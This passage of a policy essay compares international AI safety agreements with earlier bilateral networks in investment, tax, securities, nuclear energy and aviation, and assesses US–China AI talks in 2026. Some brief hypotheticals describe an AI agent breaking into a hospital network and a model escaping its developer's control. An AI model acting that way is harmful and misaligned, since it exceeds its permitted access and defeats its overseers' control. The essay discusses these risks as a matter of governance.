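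Safety frameworks have followed a similar path in the EU and California. Stelling and colleagues explain that developers can show they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets certain criteria. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. Companies once wrote these frameworks voluntarily, but the frameworks now have legal consequences, so the defenders are right on this point.

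The new laws only partly make up for the weakness of the original promises. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what counts as a violation in California, and $1 million is a small sum to a company that spends billions on computing. The Californian law also lets developers decide much of what goes in their frameworks. A company can drop a promise to pause by rewriting its framework, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons. That is more than the Seoul commitments required when several companies weakened their pledges, but only California can enforce it. Japan or Australia would have to rely on its own laws, or on whatever the company had promised it directly.

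## The view that bilateral networks can grow into regimes

Weak commitments can become stronger, as safety frameworks did when they went from company policy to law in California. Bilateral AI agreements could similarly develop from separate deals into common rules, as bilateral agreements have in other fields. Investment, taxation, securities regulation and civil nuclear power all had bilateral networks first, although scholars dispute how far investment and taxation have moved beyond them. Aviation, however, still depends on thousands of bilateral agreements.

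### Investment treaties

Germany and Pakistan signed the first bilateral investment treaty in 1959, according to Brown's review of *The Multilateralization of International Investment Law*, a book by the legal scholar Stephan Schill. In such a treaty, each country promises to treat the other's investors fairly and to compensate them if it takes their property. By the end of 2008, there were 2,676 of these treaties, according to Schill's article in Trade, Law and Development's *International Investment Law* (2010). They covered perhaps a sixth of the possible pairs among the 177 or more countries that had at least one.

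The treaties resemble one another because many of them derive from a convention on the protection of foreign property that the OECD drafted in 1967. The convention never became binding, but several rich countries copied its language into the model treaties they took to negotiations. Treaties between two developing countries now use much the same terms, which Schill takes as a sign that the terms don't simply reflect the power of the richer side.

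*The Emerging Global Regime for Investment* (Salacuse, 2010) applies regime theory to about 3,000 investment treaties and concludes that together they form an emerging global regime. Salacuse considered it unusual because governments had built it in pairs, it has no central organisation, and private arbitrators make many of the decisions. Under most of the treaties, an investor can take a government to arbitration without asking its own government for help. Pahis counts more than 1,000 such cases, which have led to tens of billions of dollars in damages. Because governments generally want to avoid paying damages, these cases are better evidence of an effect on conduct than anything in the AI agreements.

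In *The Multilateralization of International Investment Law* (2009), Schill makes the stronger claim that the network of bilateral investment treaties increasingly works like a multilateral system, though he does not say that thousands of treaties are equivalent to one. His argument depends heavily on the most-favoured-nation clause, which almost all of the treaties contain.

### How a most-favoured-nation clause works

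Imagine three countries called Arden, Belmora and Cassia. Arden signs an investment treaty with Belmora. If Arden takes over a Belmoran company's property, it must pay the value shown in the company's accounts. The treaty also has a most-favoured-nation clause, under which Arden must treat Belmoran investors no worse than investors from any other country.

Some years later Arden wants Cassian money for a railway. To get it, Arden promises Cassian investors the full market price for anything it takes from them. Belmora has no part in the talks.

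Arden then nationalises a copper mine that belongs to a Belmoran company. The mine's book value is $60 million, but it would sell for $100 million. Without the clause, Arden's treaty with Belmora would give the company $60 million. A Cassian owner would have received $100 million, so the Belmoran company invokes the clause to claim the same amount. Belmora thus gets the benefit of Arden's promise to Cassia without a new treaty.

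The clause can only improve the terms. If Arden had promised Cassian investors half the accounting value, Belmoran investors would still have been entitled to the full value. A country without a treaty with Arden gets nothing, because it has no clause to invoke.

Real cases have worked roughly this way. *MFN Clauses as Bilateral Commitments to Multilateralism* (Schill, 2017) describes *CME v. Czech Republic*, in which the tribunal held that an investor could use an MFN clause to claim the better compensation terms in another Czech treaty. Tribunals disagree more about procedure. One let an investor use a shorter waiting period from another of Spain's treaties, but a second tribunal refused to let an investor use a broader right to arbitration from Bulgaria's other treaties.

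Even the borrowing of better substantive terms is now disputed. Batifort and Heath argue in *The New Debate on the Interpretation of MFN Clauses in Investment Treaties* that tribunals have ignored real differences in wording, and that governments increasingly question the practice. Schill rejects their reading of older treaties but accepts that newer ones, such as the agreement between the EU and Canada, narrow the clause. Governments can therefore exclude such borrowing from new treaties if they think it has become too generous.

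### The failed investment agreement and the sceptics

If the treaties had produced common rules, governments might have been expected to put those rules in one text. OECD members tried from 1995 to 1998 with the Multilateral Agreement on Investment, which would have combined protection for investors with wider access to one another's markets. Campaigners published a draft and attacked it as a charter for big business, and governments quarrelled over exemptions for culture and American sanctions on companies that dealt with Cuba. France withdrew in October 1998, and the talks collapsed.

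Schill attributes earlier failures to disagreement between countries that export capital and countries that import it. The exporters then turned to bilateral talks, where they had more bargaining power. That disagreement explains less about the 1998 failure, when most of the negotiators were rich countries. They had asked poorer countries for similar protections, but were probably less willing to let one another's companies sue them.

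*A BIT on Custom* (Alvarez 2009) reports that many scholars, perhaps most, see bilateral investment treaties as special deals that bind only the two parties. Alvarez disagrees with them. He identifies M. Sornarajah as the leading critic, who thought it premature to draw any significant rule of international law from the treaties because their standards diverged so much.

A dispute over a Czech media company illustrates the sceptics' point. The Dutch firm that was the company's direct shareholder brought a claim under the Dutch treaty, and the American who controlled that firm brought another under the American treaty. One tribunal awarded about $270 million and the other awarded nothing.

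These critics mostly dispute whether the treaties create law for countries that never signed them. A regime in Krasner's sense doesn't need to do that, so Salacuse and Sornarajah could both be right. In a reply to Salacuse's article, also titled *The Emerging Global Regime for Investment*, Wells (2010) accepts that a regime is emerging but adds that the treaties' wording varies considerably and that much of the investment between rich countries falls outside the regime. The network is probably a regime, but an uneven one that has never produced a common treaty.

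### Tax treaties

Without a tax treaty, a Dutch company with a shop in India may owe tax on the shop's profits in both countries. Governments have signed more than 3,000 bilateral treaties to prevent this. The League of Nations published models for them in 1928, and the OECD has maintained its own since 1963. Its model comes with a commentary on each article, which officials and courts in many countries consult. Two treaties with the same wording are therefore likely to be interpreted the same way, which the wording alone would not ensure.

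Reuven Avi-Yonah argued in *International Tax as International Law* (2007) that bilateral tax treaties and national tax laws together form an international tax regime. He estimated that about three-quarters of the words in any two treaties are identical. He also found common principles behind them, above all that income from cross-border business should be taxed exactly once, which rules out both double taxation and no taxation.

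In *International Tax Arbitrage and the 'International Tax System'* (2000), the tax lawyer David Rosenbloom had denied that any such system exists. If a company exploits a mismatch between two countries' laws to deduct the same loss in both, Avi-Yonah would say it has defeated the purpose of the international regime. Rosenbloom would say it has obeyed two separate national laws.

Governments later moved some way towards Avi-Yonah's position. After the financial crisis of 2008, voters were angry that some multinational companies paid very little tax, and the G20 backed an OECD project to close the gaps that allowed this. The project led to a convention that 68 countries and territories signed or joined in June 2017. The convention amends existing treaties without replacing them. Each government lists the treaties it wants to change, and the new terms apply to a treaty if both of its parties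 have listed it. The first lists matched on more than 1,100 treaties, which would have taken many years to renegotiate bilaterally.

Governments can reject many of the convention's terms but must accept a minimum standard against abuse. The standard includes a statement that tax treaties aren't meant to create opportunities for tax evasion or avoidance. This is close to Avi-Yonah's principle, although it does not cover every mismatch that leaves income untaxed. The common rules have spread even though the United States, the world's largest economy, did not sign.

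### Securities regulators

Securities regulators police trade in shares and bonds. If someone in Toronto uses inside information to buy shares in New York through a bank in Zurich, the American regulator may need records from Canada and Switzerland. The US Securities and Exchange Commission signed its first memorandum on sharing such information with the Swiss in 1982, and two decades later it had about 30. Other regulators signed their own, and there seems to be no reliable worldwide count. The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), to which the regulators belong, called the result a "complicated network" that was cumbersome to use without a framework of rules (IOSCO 2022). It was marking 20 years of the arrangement that replaced the network.

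The replacement was a single text, IOSCO's *Multilateral Memorandum of Understanding Concerning Consultation and Cooperation* (2002). It cites the attacks of 11 September 2001 as a reason for wider cooperation. It isn't legally binding, but it is far more specific than the AI memoranda. A regulator that receives a request must give the fullest help its laws permit, including records that identify the real owner of an account. It can't refuse on the ground that the suspected conduct would be legal in its own country. It may refuse for a few other reasons, such as essential national interest, but must then explain why and consult the other regulator. Regulators must also make reasonable efforts to pass on useful information without being asked.

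Under the text, regulators must keep what they receive confidential and need consent to use it for a purpose outside the original request. Britain's memorandum with Anthropic, by contrast, leaves open whether the British institute may warn its Australian counterpart about a dangerous model.

IOSCO lets a regulator sign only if it has the necessary legal powers. An applicant fills in a questionnaire about its powers and attaches the relevant laws. A team of experienced regulators checks the answers, a screening group makes a recommendation, and a committee of three chairmen decides. The Ontario Securities Commission (2002) reports that it was accepted on 16 October 2002. The check gives little indication of how helpful a regulator will be, but the committee can later expel a member that has become unwilling or unable to keep to the terms.

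A regulator that lacks the necessary powers can commit to seeking them and join a separate list. According to DerivSource, 67 jurisdictions at one stage had full status, and another 43 had gone through the checks and were expected to remove the obstacles to joining. IOSCO also made signing a condition of full membership, which gave regulators a reason to ask their parliaments for new laws.

The memorandum had eight signatories in its first year and 86 by its tenth anniversary. By then they covered more than 94 per cent of the world's securities markets, according to Mondo Visione's *The IOSCO MMoU*. In October 2022 it had 129 signatories. Linking every pair of them separately would take 8,256 bilateral memoranda. Requests for information rose from 56 in 2003 to 5,532 in 2021. Some of that growth must come from added members, and some requests might otherwise have gone through bilateral channels.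 Even so, regulators now share confidential records thousands of times a year under a memorandum that no court can enforce.

The rules have also become stricter. In 2017 IOSCO approved an enhanced version for regulators that can, for instance, share telephone and internet records and compel people to attend interviews, as SFC's *IOSCO EMMOU* explains. The older text remains in force for regulators that don't yet have such powers.

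Few scholars deny that this cooperation is real, but under Dimitrov and colleagues' strict definition it would be a nonregime because there is no binding treaty. Pierre-Hugues Verdier raised a more practical doubt in *Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* (2009), arguing that networks of regulators are poor at settling conflicts over who bears the costs of a rule and at enforcing what they agree. Sharing records avoids much of this difficulty because regulators that help others expect to need help themselves later.

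This is the closest precedent for agreements between safety institutes. In both fields, technical agencies use non-binding memoranda to exchange sensitive information about private companies. The precedent is encouraging for non-binding texts, but less so for rules on delaying a product, which could cost one country's companies much more than another's.

### Civil nuclear cooperation

In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed sharing nuclear technology for peaceful uses. The United States signed an agreement with Turkey in 1955 and had about 40 such agreements by the end of the decade. It supplied research reactors and uranium, and its partners promised not to use them for weapons. American inspectors could check that the partners kept the promise, and these checks are called *safeguards*.

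Governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957, and many of the American agreements provided for transferring safeguards to it. In 1963 the United States, Japan and the agency signed an agreement under which the agency's inspectors replaced American ones. Other transfers followed. The bilateral deals on fuel and reactors continued, with the agency as their common inspector.

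The United States had good reasons to hand inspections over to an international body. Other governments found an international inspector easier to accept than an American one. Common checks also made it harder for a rival supplier to win orders by offering looser ones.

The agency still inspected mainly what suppliers or governments had placed under its safeguards. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 after France and China had tested their own bombs, turned an obligation attached to each shipment into a general rule. It requires members without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material, including material they produce themselves.

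Almost nobody denies that a regime resulted, but Richard Betts doubted that it had much effect. He wrote in 2000 that he could think of no country that had given up seeking nuclear weapons because of the treaty. His objection is hard to test, since a government that renounces weapons usually has several reasons. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They found that ratifying the treaty made countries less likely to pursue nuclear weapons, even after accounting for countries already willing to forgo them being more likely to join.

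The four cases differ in how far they moved from separate deals.

| Field | Bilateral agreements | What joined them | Common instrument | Doubts about a regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 2,676 by the end of 2008 | Model texts, most-favoured-nation clauses, arbitration | None; talks failed in 1998 | Sornarajah: standards diverge too much |
| Tax | More than 3,000 | OECD model and commentary | Binding convention, 2017 | Rosenbloom: no international system exists |
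| Securities | About 30 American ones; no reliable total | IOSCO and its admission checks | Non-binding memorandum, 2002 | A nonregime on Dimitrov and colleagues' strict definition |
| Nuclear energy | About 40 American ones by 1960 | Transfer of safeguards to the IAEA | Binding treaty, 1968 | Betts: little effect on conduct |

### A network that stayed bilateral

These cases are well known partly because common rules emerged, so they can't show how often that happens. Air travel is a useful check. At a 1944 conference in Chicago, governments agreed on common arrangements for safety and navigation but not on which airlines could fly where. They have mostly negotiated routes through bilateral agreements ever since.

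In 1946, Britain and the United States signed an air routes agreement in Bermuda that many other governments used as a model. There are now several thousand such agreements. Aviation has a strong technical body, the International Civil Aviation Organization, and governments and airlines have good reason to want simpler rules. European Union members created a single market for their airlines, but a wider 2001 agreement on open routes attracted only a handful of countries.

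This is probably because a route is worth more when competitors can't use it. For three decades until 2008, Britain let only two American airlines fly to Heathrow. A most-favoured-nation clause would have forced it to give other countries the same access, leaving it with less to trade. Safety rules are different, because an airline gains when foreign pilots and controllers follow the same procedures.

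Extradition is another reason not to rely on model texts. Alvarez mentions in passing that bilateral extradition treaties, unlike investment treaties, have an accepted model. But outside Europe, extradition still depends largely on separate treaties.

AI governance could divide as aviation has, with common testing methods spreading widely while access to unreleased models remains bilateral. The institutes already develop testing methods together, and each gains when the others improve them. Early access to an unreleased model is more like a landing slot at Heathrow, because governments and companies can trade it for investment, goodwill or political support.

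### Which mechanisms the AI agreements have

| Mechanism | Where it worked | The AI agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Copied model text | Investment, tax | Partly: similar clauses, but no accepted model or shared commentary |
| Clauses that extend benefits to others | Investment | None in the published texts |
| Common technical body | Tax, securities, nuclear energy | Partly: the institutes' network develops methods but can't grant access to models |
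| Admission standards | Securities | None comparable |
| A shock that increases demand for rules | Tax, securities, nuclear energy | Yes: the incidents of 2026, though no common testing agreement has resulted |

A most-favoured-nation clause on early access to models might backfire, because a company that has to extend each concession to every partner institute has a reason not to make any. The clause would also be useless if the developer's home government blocked foreign access.

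Admission standards could make developers less reluctant to let new institutes test their models. A company may fear that a new institute would leak an unreleased model or lack the skill to test it. A shared check on security, staff and confidentiality would ease some of that worry, and a provisional list like IOSCO's would give countries such as Kenya a way to qualify. Existing members could also use the standards as an excuse to keep out governments they don't like, so it would matter who did the screening.

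Past shocks give only limited reason to expect that a crisis would produce an AI regime. The attacks of 2001 and the financial crisis pushed governments towards texts that existing organisations already had the expertise to write. The institutes' network might write such texts for AI, but it has much less authority than the OECD had in tax. Its members would also have to turn joint tests into agreed duties, which nobody has yet asked them to do.

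### How AI differs from the precedents

Companies are parties to many of the AI agreements. In the other networks, only governments or their agencies made commitments, even when companies benefited or had to follow the resulting rules. A Canadian securities regulator can order a bank to produce records for a Brazilian regulator. The British institute has to ask Anthropic for a model, so it would fail an entry test like IOSCO's, which requires the power to obtain the information a partner needs. A common agreement among the institutes would therefore need either the developers' signatures or new laws to support it.

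The technology also changes much faster. Securities regulators took 20 years to get from the first American memorandum to the common one, and the nuclear agreements took 13 years to lead to a treaty. The first agreement between safety institutes dates only from April 2024, so the lack of a common text is weak evidence that none will come. But developers can release several generations of models while officials negotiate. A rule that a tester must receive each new model 30 days before release could survive those changes, while a fixed list of test questions could be out of date before anyone signed it. The tax precedent suggests putting the main duties in the agreement and the technical detail in guidance that experts can revise.

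The most serious difference between AI agreements and those on investment or sharing regulators' records may be that few countries have frontier AI developers. Investment increasingly flows in both directions, and any regulator may need another's records, so each side can expect something in return. Britain, Japan and Australia can offer the United States good testers and useful intelligence, but they have no equally advanced models for it to test.

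Nuclear energy shows that a dominant supplier can support common rules. The United States was the main Western source of reactors and enriched uranium in the 1950s, but it still handed its inspections over to the IAEA. Those inspections, however, took place in the countries that bought the technology. The United States accepted IAEA inspections of some of its own civilian plants only as a voluntary offer, and it kept the right to exclude sites on national security grounds. With AI, the buyers want to examine the supplier's product before it goes on sale.

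The Soviet Union, the other nuclear superpower, also had to agree. It resisted the agency's safeguards in the early years and began to support them in 1963. The United States could transfer its own bilateral agreements without Soviet help, but it could not have turned them into the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

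## Whether the United States and China share a regime

China's position now resembles the Soviet Union's in the nuclear talks. The United States can add to its testing agreements without China, but most frontier developers are in one of the two countries, so rules that exclude China don't cover some of the strongest models. If a Chinese company released an open-weight model that could help design a dangerous virus, people in Tokyo or Nairobi could download it, whatever their governments had agreed with Anthropic.

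Relations between the United States and China matter to all four views of the agreements. Neither country signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November 2026. If they nevertheless followed common rules with each other, the claim that a regime already exists would be much stronger. The alliance view would be weaker, because allies don't usually send early warnings to the country they have allied against. Sceptics would learn more from seeing rivals keep one difficult promise than from seeing friendly countries keep ten easy ones. For people who expect bilateral networks to grow into regimes, China is the hardest country to bring in and probably the most important.

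Two states can in principle form a regime, as Ruggie accepted. In the 1980s, scholars disagreed about whether two states that threaten each other's survival could form one.

### Jervis's conditions and Nye's reply

Robert Jervis set out four conditions for a security regime in *Security Regimes* (1982), published in the same special issue as Krasner's definition. The great powers must prefer a regulated world to one in which each looks after itself. Each must believe the others share that preference. They must not see expansion as the best way to be safe. All must regard both war and pursuing security alone as costly.

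Jervis thought these conditions were harder to meet in security than in trade. A government that lowers its guard against the wrong rival may lose a war, rather than just the exports it would lose by trusting the wrong partner over tariffs. His best example of success was the Concert of Europe, through which the great powers managed their disputes for some years after Napoleon's defeat in 1815.

He doubted that the United States and the Soviet Union had anything similar. They avoided fighting each other directly, but he thought fear of nuclear war was enough to explain that without a regime. Levy and colleagues, by contrast, counted the superpowers' spheres of influence as a tacit regime.

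In his reply, *Nuclear Learning and U.S.–Soviet Security Regimes* (1987), Joseph Nye agreed that the relationship as a whole was not a regime, but he found partial regimes on particular subjects, such as preventing the spread of nuclear weapons and avoiding accidents. Both governments had gradually learned that a false alarm or a confused officer could start a war that neither wanted. They set up a hotline in 1963, and in 1971 they agreed to notify each other at once of any accident that risked detonating a nuclear weapon. Nye also thought that officials who followed shared procedures could get used to them and learn how the other side behaves.

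Jervis's doubt still applies to some of these measures, since a government gives up very little by warning a rival about an accident that might otherwise start a nuclear war. Cases in which both sides gave up something they found useful support Nye's argument better.

### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

In the 1960s, American and Soviet ships and aircraft regularly harassed one another. Destroyers cut across each other's bows, pilots flew low over enemy decks, and crews aimed their guns at passing ships. In May 1967, the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days in the Sea of Japan. A year later, a Soviet bomber crashed into the sea after flying close to an American aircraft carrier.

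The two navies negotiated rules, and the US navy secretary, John Warner, and the Soviet admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed them in Moscow in May 1972. Ships may not stage mock attacks by pointing guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's vessels, or shine searchlights at the bridges of those vessels. A ship watching the other fleet must keep far enough away to avoid a collision. Pilots may not perform aerobatics over ships or drop objects near them. Each side must normally give three to five days' notice of any exercise that could endanger shipping.

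The agreement doesn't limit how many warships either side may have or where on the high seas they may sail. Both navies could accept it partly because it made their rivalry safer without trying to end it.

Each navy reported incidents to the other through its naval attachés. Once a year, officers from both sides met to review the complaints. Most of them had commanded ships, so they could discuss whether a turn had been reckless without arguing about the Cold War. The meetings continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 and after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983.

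John Lehman, the US navy secretary and a critic of the Soviet Union, said in 1985 that incidents were far less frequent than in the 1960s and early 1970s. Captains already had a good reason not to hit other ships, so the agreement does not explain all of that restraint. But the two navies also gave up much of their harassment, even though it gave crews practice, tested the other side's reactions and drove away spies.

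The United States and the Soviet Union didn't completely give up confrontations at sea. In February 1988 Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ones in the Black Sea, in waters the Soviet Union claimed as its own. The governments disagreed about whether foreign warships had a right to pass through. In 1989 they signed a common interpretation of the law on that point. By the criteria of Levy and colleagues, they behaved like parties that accept that rules apply to them.

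China and the United States have found it harder to keep up this sort of routine. They have held talks on safety at sea since 1998, but China cancelled them in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The talks resumed only in April 2024. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A channel for AI incidents could fail in the same way when the two sides most needed it.

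### Geneva and Lima

The first official US–China talks on AI took place in Geneva in May 2024. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the State Department's acting envoy for critical technology and a National Security Council official led the American delegation, and the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese one. The two governments published separate accounts. American officials complained about China's misuse of AI, and Chinese officials about American restrictions on technology.

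In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments reported this, but they signed no agreement and set up no way to verify compliance. In mid-2026 the Asia Society analysts called the affirmation the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries so far. Both sides probably gave up little by making it, since no president is likely to want a machine to make that decision.

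The Geneva channel ended when Donald Trump replaced Biden. The same analysts blame its staffing, because the delegations came mainly from diplomatic and security offices that lacked the skill to test frontier models or the authority to act on the results. A simpler explanation is that Trump didn't want to continue Biden's project, in which case better staffing might not have saved it.

### The summits in Beijing and Washington

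Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Four days later, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun announced that the two leaders had agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Washington had issued no matching statement when the Asia Society analysts wrote, and they took this as a sign that Washington was less ready for the talks than Beijing.

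Academics disagreed about how much the Beijing summit achieved. In a hopeful assessment, Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai said the meeting had helped move AI into a more pragmatic framework for talks. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, the sociologist Junmin Wang called the summit "almost unfruitful" on science and technology.

The two governments planned to start talks in September with modest aims. One person quoted in the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) expected them to try to agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model.

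The American proposal was more practical. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in New York that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the proposal left out export controls on chips. The Incidents at Sea Agreement had similarly left out the size of the two fleets.

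Xi came to Washington later that week, and on 26 September both governments announced that they would set up a channel for AI incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. They do not seem to have published a text. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) noted as the summit was ending that it had produced no formal agreement on AI.

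The channel was still not working by mid-November. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the two countries were still establishing it, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He also expected them to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release. If they did, Washington would be discussing the same subject with China as it does with Britain and Japan, though probably in much less detail.

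### Shenzhen and the "minimum guardrails"

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate more closely to guard against AI's safety risks and always keep it under human control. The White House published no account of its own in the days that followed.

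BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the leaders had agreed to establish "minimum guardrails". No major news organisation or official account seems to have confirmed that wording. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported Trump as saying only that he and Xi agreed that guardrails were good. They could have agreed on that without having any particular guardrail in mind.

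Bessent made the most specific claim the next day. He told CNBC that the presidents had agreed on a role for humans in military decisions that use AI, as reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But he described the understanding in two ways. He said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that the technology makes, and also that "no major military operation" should start without a human.

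These rules are quite different. Suppose a general orders an attack by 500 drones, and the drones then choose their own targets. The attack would satisfy the second version because a human launched it, but it would break the first because machines decided whom to hit. Xi's published remark about human control is too general to show which version he accepted, if either. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported on 28 November that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

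Trump and Xi were willing to put their positions on other subjects in writing. On the day of their meeting, they joined Russian President Vladimir Putin in a four-point declaration, which Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) reproduces in full. It covers reform of the United Nations, fuel supplies, the immunity of state officials and nuclear war, but none of its points mentions AI.

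| Meeting | What the two sides agreed | Who reported it | Joint text on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | No commitment announced | Both governments, separately | None |
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control of decisions to use nuclear weapons | Both governments | None signed |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Government talks on AI | China | None public |
| Washington, September 2026 | A channel for AI incidents | Both governments | None public |
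| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Closer coordination on safety; a human role in military decisions | China on the first, Bessent on the second | None public |

Trump and Xi may take the matter further at the G20 summit in Miami, due on 14 and 15 December. AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026) quotes Trump as saying that Xi plans to attend. Mediafax's *Putin l-a refuzat pe Trump* lists the summit's main themes as lighter economic regulation, energy security and new technologies.

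### Trump's opposition to global rules

On the day he met Xi in Shenzhen, Trump told the other Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. But that week he also told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate regulation for safety and would work on it together.

His administration had taken the same position on global rules in September 2025, when Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert central control over AI.

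Trump's two statements are compatible if he objects to who makes the rules more than to the rules themselves. A deal with Xi leaves each president free to interpret it and to walk away. An international body could outvote the United States or tell it how to treat Google. On this reading, Trump could accept a regime with China on a few dangers while opposing a global one. Alternatively, he may have told each audience what it wanted to hear. He has not yet had to choose between the two positions.

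His position makes a US–China arrangement less likely to grow into a wider system. The American nuclear agreements led to a common system partly because Washington was willing to hand inspections over to an international agency. If the Trump administration treats such agencies as a threat, even a successful channel with China may not extend to other countries.

### The six tests applied to the channel

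The channel is strongest on *shared aims*. Both governments have said publicly that they want to reduce the risks of AI and keep it under human control, and a warning system serves both aims. They agree less about where the danger comes from. Bessent argued that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The Asia Society analysts add that Chinese researchers want access to the systems whose safety they assess, which officials in Washington can easily see as an attempt to obtain American technology.

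The channel does not yet meet the *general rules* criterion. Neither government has published a definition of a serious incident or a deadline for reporting one. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's network and left within an hour without doing any damage, Washington could reasonably decide either to report it or not to. To be useful, the 1972 agreement had to give captains more specific rules than an instruction to avoid serious incidents.

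*Shared procedures* are at an early stage because the governments have not finished setting up the channel. Another round of talks was due in November, and neither side appears to have announced any results. The talks have no equivalent of the naval officers' annual review, where people who know the work examine each case.

The governments also lack the information they would need to send. A commentary in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, points out that no American federal law requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous abilities to the government. The White House accord that six of them signed sets no deadline for reporting. China's government has more power over its companies, but it divides that power among several agencies, and many of the best technical experts work in institutes that can't demand access to models. Neither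 government commands its AI laboratories the way each navy commanded the ships it made promises about in 1972, although China comes closer.

The channel creates no known obligations to other countries. If China warned the United States that a model had escaped its developer's control, neither would owe Japan or Brazil the same warning. This would rule out a multilateral arrangement, but the two countries could still share a regime, because Krasner's definition doesn't require obligations to third countries.

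There is no public evidence of an *effect on conduct*, since the channel is not known to have carried a warning yet. The first real test would be an incident that embarrasses the government reporting it. A country that admits losing control of one of its models gives its rival a propaganda victory and perhaps a clue about how to attack the model.

The record on *survival* is mixed. The Geneva talks ended with a change of president. But the principle of human control, which Biden and Xi applied to nuclear weapons in 2024, came back under Trump in a broader form, so it seems to have outlasted those talks. The new talks also survived a small shock when Xi renewed his call for cooperation three days after Washington tightened its chip controls. Guo Shan, an economist at the research firm Hutong, told CNA that the prospects for safety talks had nevertheless probably narrowed. She blamed a scandal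 over the alleged diversion of Nvidia chips to China, which had exposed divisions in Washington and left Beijing unsure whom to talk to.

Jervis's conditions help explain these results. The incidents of 2026 made the harm from everyone acting alone easier to see. But his warning about expansion fits the competition over AI well, if it also extends from territory to technology. When both governments believe that being ahead is safest, each will see a limit on its own progress as a danger. That makes a general security regime on AI unlikely in the near future. The narrower kind of regime Nye describes is more plausible, because a country can report an accident without giving up its lead.

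### A treaty or a layered dialogue

Some researchers want much more than a channel. In 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants governments to prevent the early development of superintelligence, proposed an agreement that the United States and China would lead. It would limit the size of training runs and track AI chips.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews other proposals for international agreements and adds its own. Most of the proposals set a threshold based on *compute*, the number of calculations used to train a model, and apply strict rules to models above it. Compute is a rough measure of what a model can do, but it depends on physical chips from a small number of suppliers, so inspectors have something to look for.

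The proposed thresholds range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ calculations, a 10,000-fold difference. Several proposals would add a higher threshold, above which only a joint international laboratory could build models. Any threshold would need regular revision, because developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less compute.

Under the treaty that Scholefield and colleagues recommend, auditors would examine models, security and company management above the threshold. An international network of safety institutes would oversee the audits and could order a developer to pause if the risks were unacceptable, a power the existing network lacks. The proposal would achieve little without the United States and China, though it isn't specific to them.

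The channel most obviously lacks general rules and duties that extend to other members, and a treaty of this kind would supply both. It would also require far more trust. China would have to let foreigners inspect its data centres, and the United States would have to let an international network order an American company to pause in the middle of a race. Scholefield and colleagues note that current evaluations can't show that a model is safe, so an order to pause could rest on disputed evidence.

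The Asia Society analysts expect something looser to emerge over at least one to two years. Expert bodies would exchange methods for testing models, while security officials and diplomats supervised the process and kept it connected to their leaders. The two sides would agree on small measures to address dangers they both recognise, starting with cyberattacks and the misuse of biology. If things went well, they might then address loss of control over AI.

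Their main worry is that the people who understand frontier models can't make the decisions. CAISI, as the American institute was called when they wrote, had the best testers but no power over releases. China's nearest equivalent, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of research institutions, some of which test models, though the network itself doesn't. An agreement between these two bodies might be technically excellent and have no effect on either government.

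The analysts are less clear about where to begin. They list cybersecurity among the first subjects but warn that Chinese hacking of American infrastructure makes it especially sensitive. Nuclear and biological misuse looks easier to discuss, since neither government wants to help a third party build nuclear or biological weapons. The US Department of Energy has been testing Anthropic's models for nuclear risks since 2024, and China's AI safety framework covers nuclear, biological and chemical misuse. Both sides therefore have something to discuss, though much of the American work is secret.

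| Test | What a layered dialogue could add | What a treaty could add |
|---|---|---|
| Shared aims | A common list of dangers | A formal statement of purpose |
| General rules | Definitions and deadlines for warnings | A threshold that applies to every developer |
| Shared procedures | Regular meetings of testers and officials | Audits and a body that can order a pause |
| Obligations beyond the pair | Little, unless other countries join | Duties to all members |
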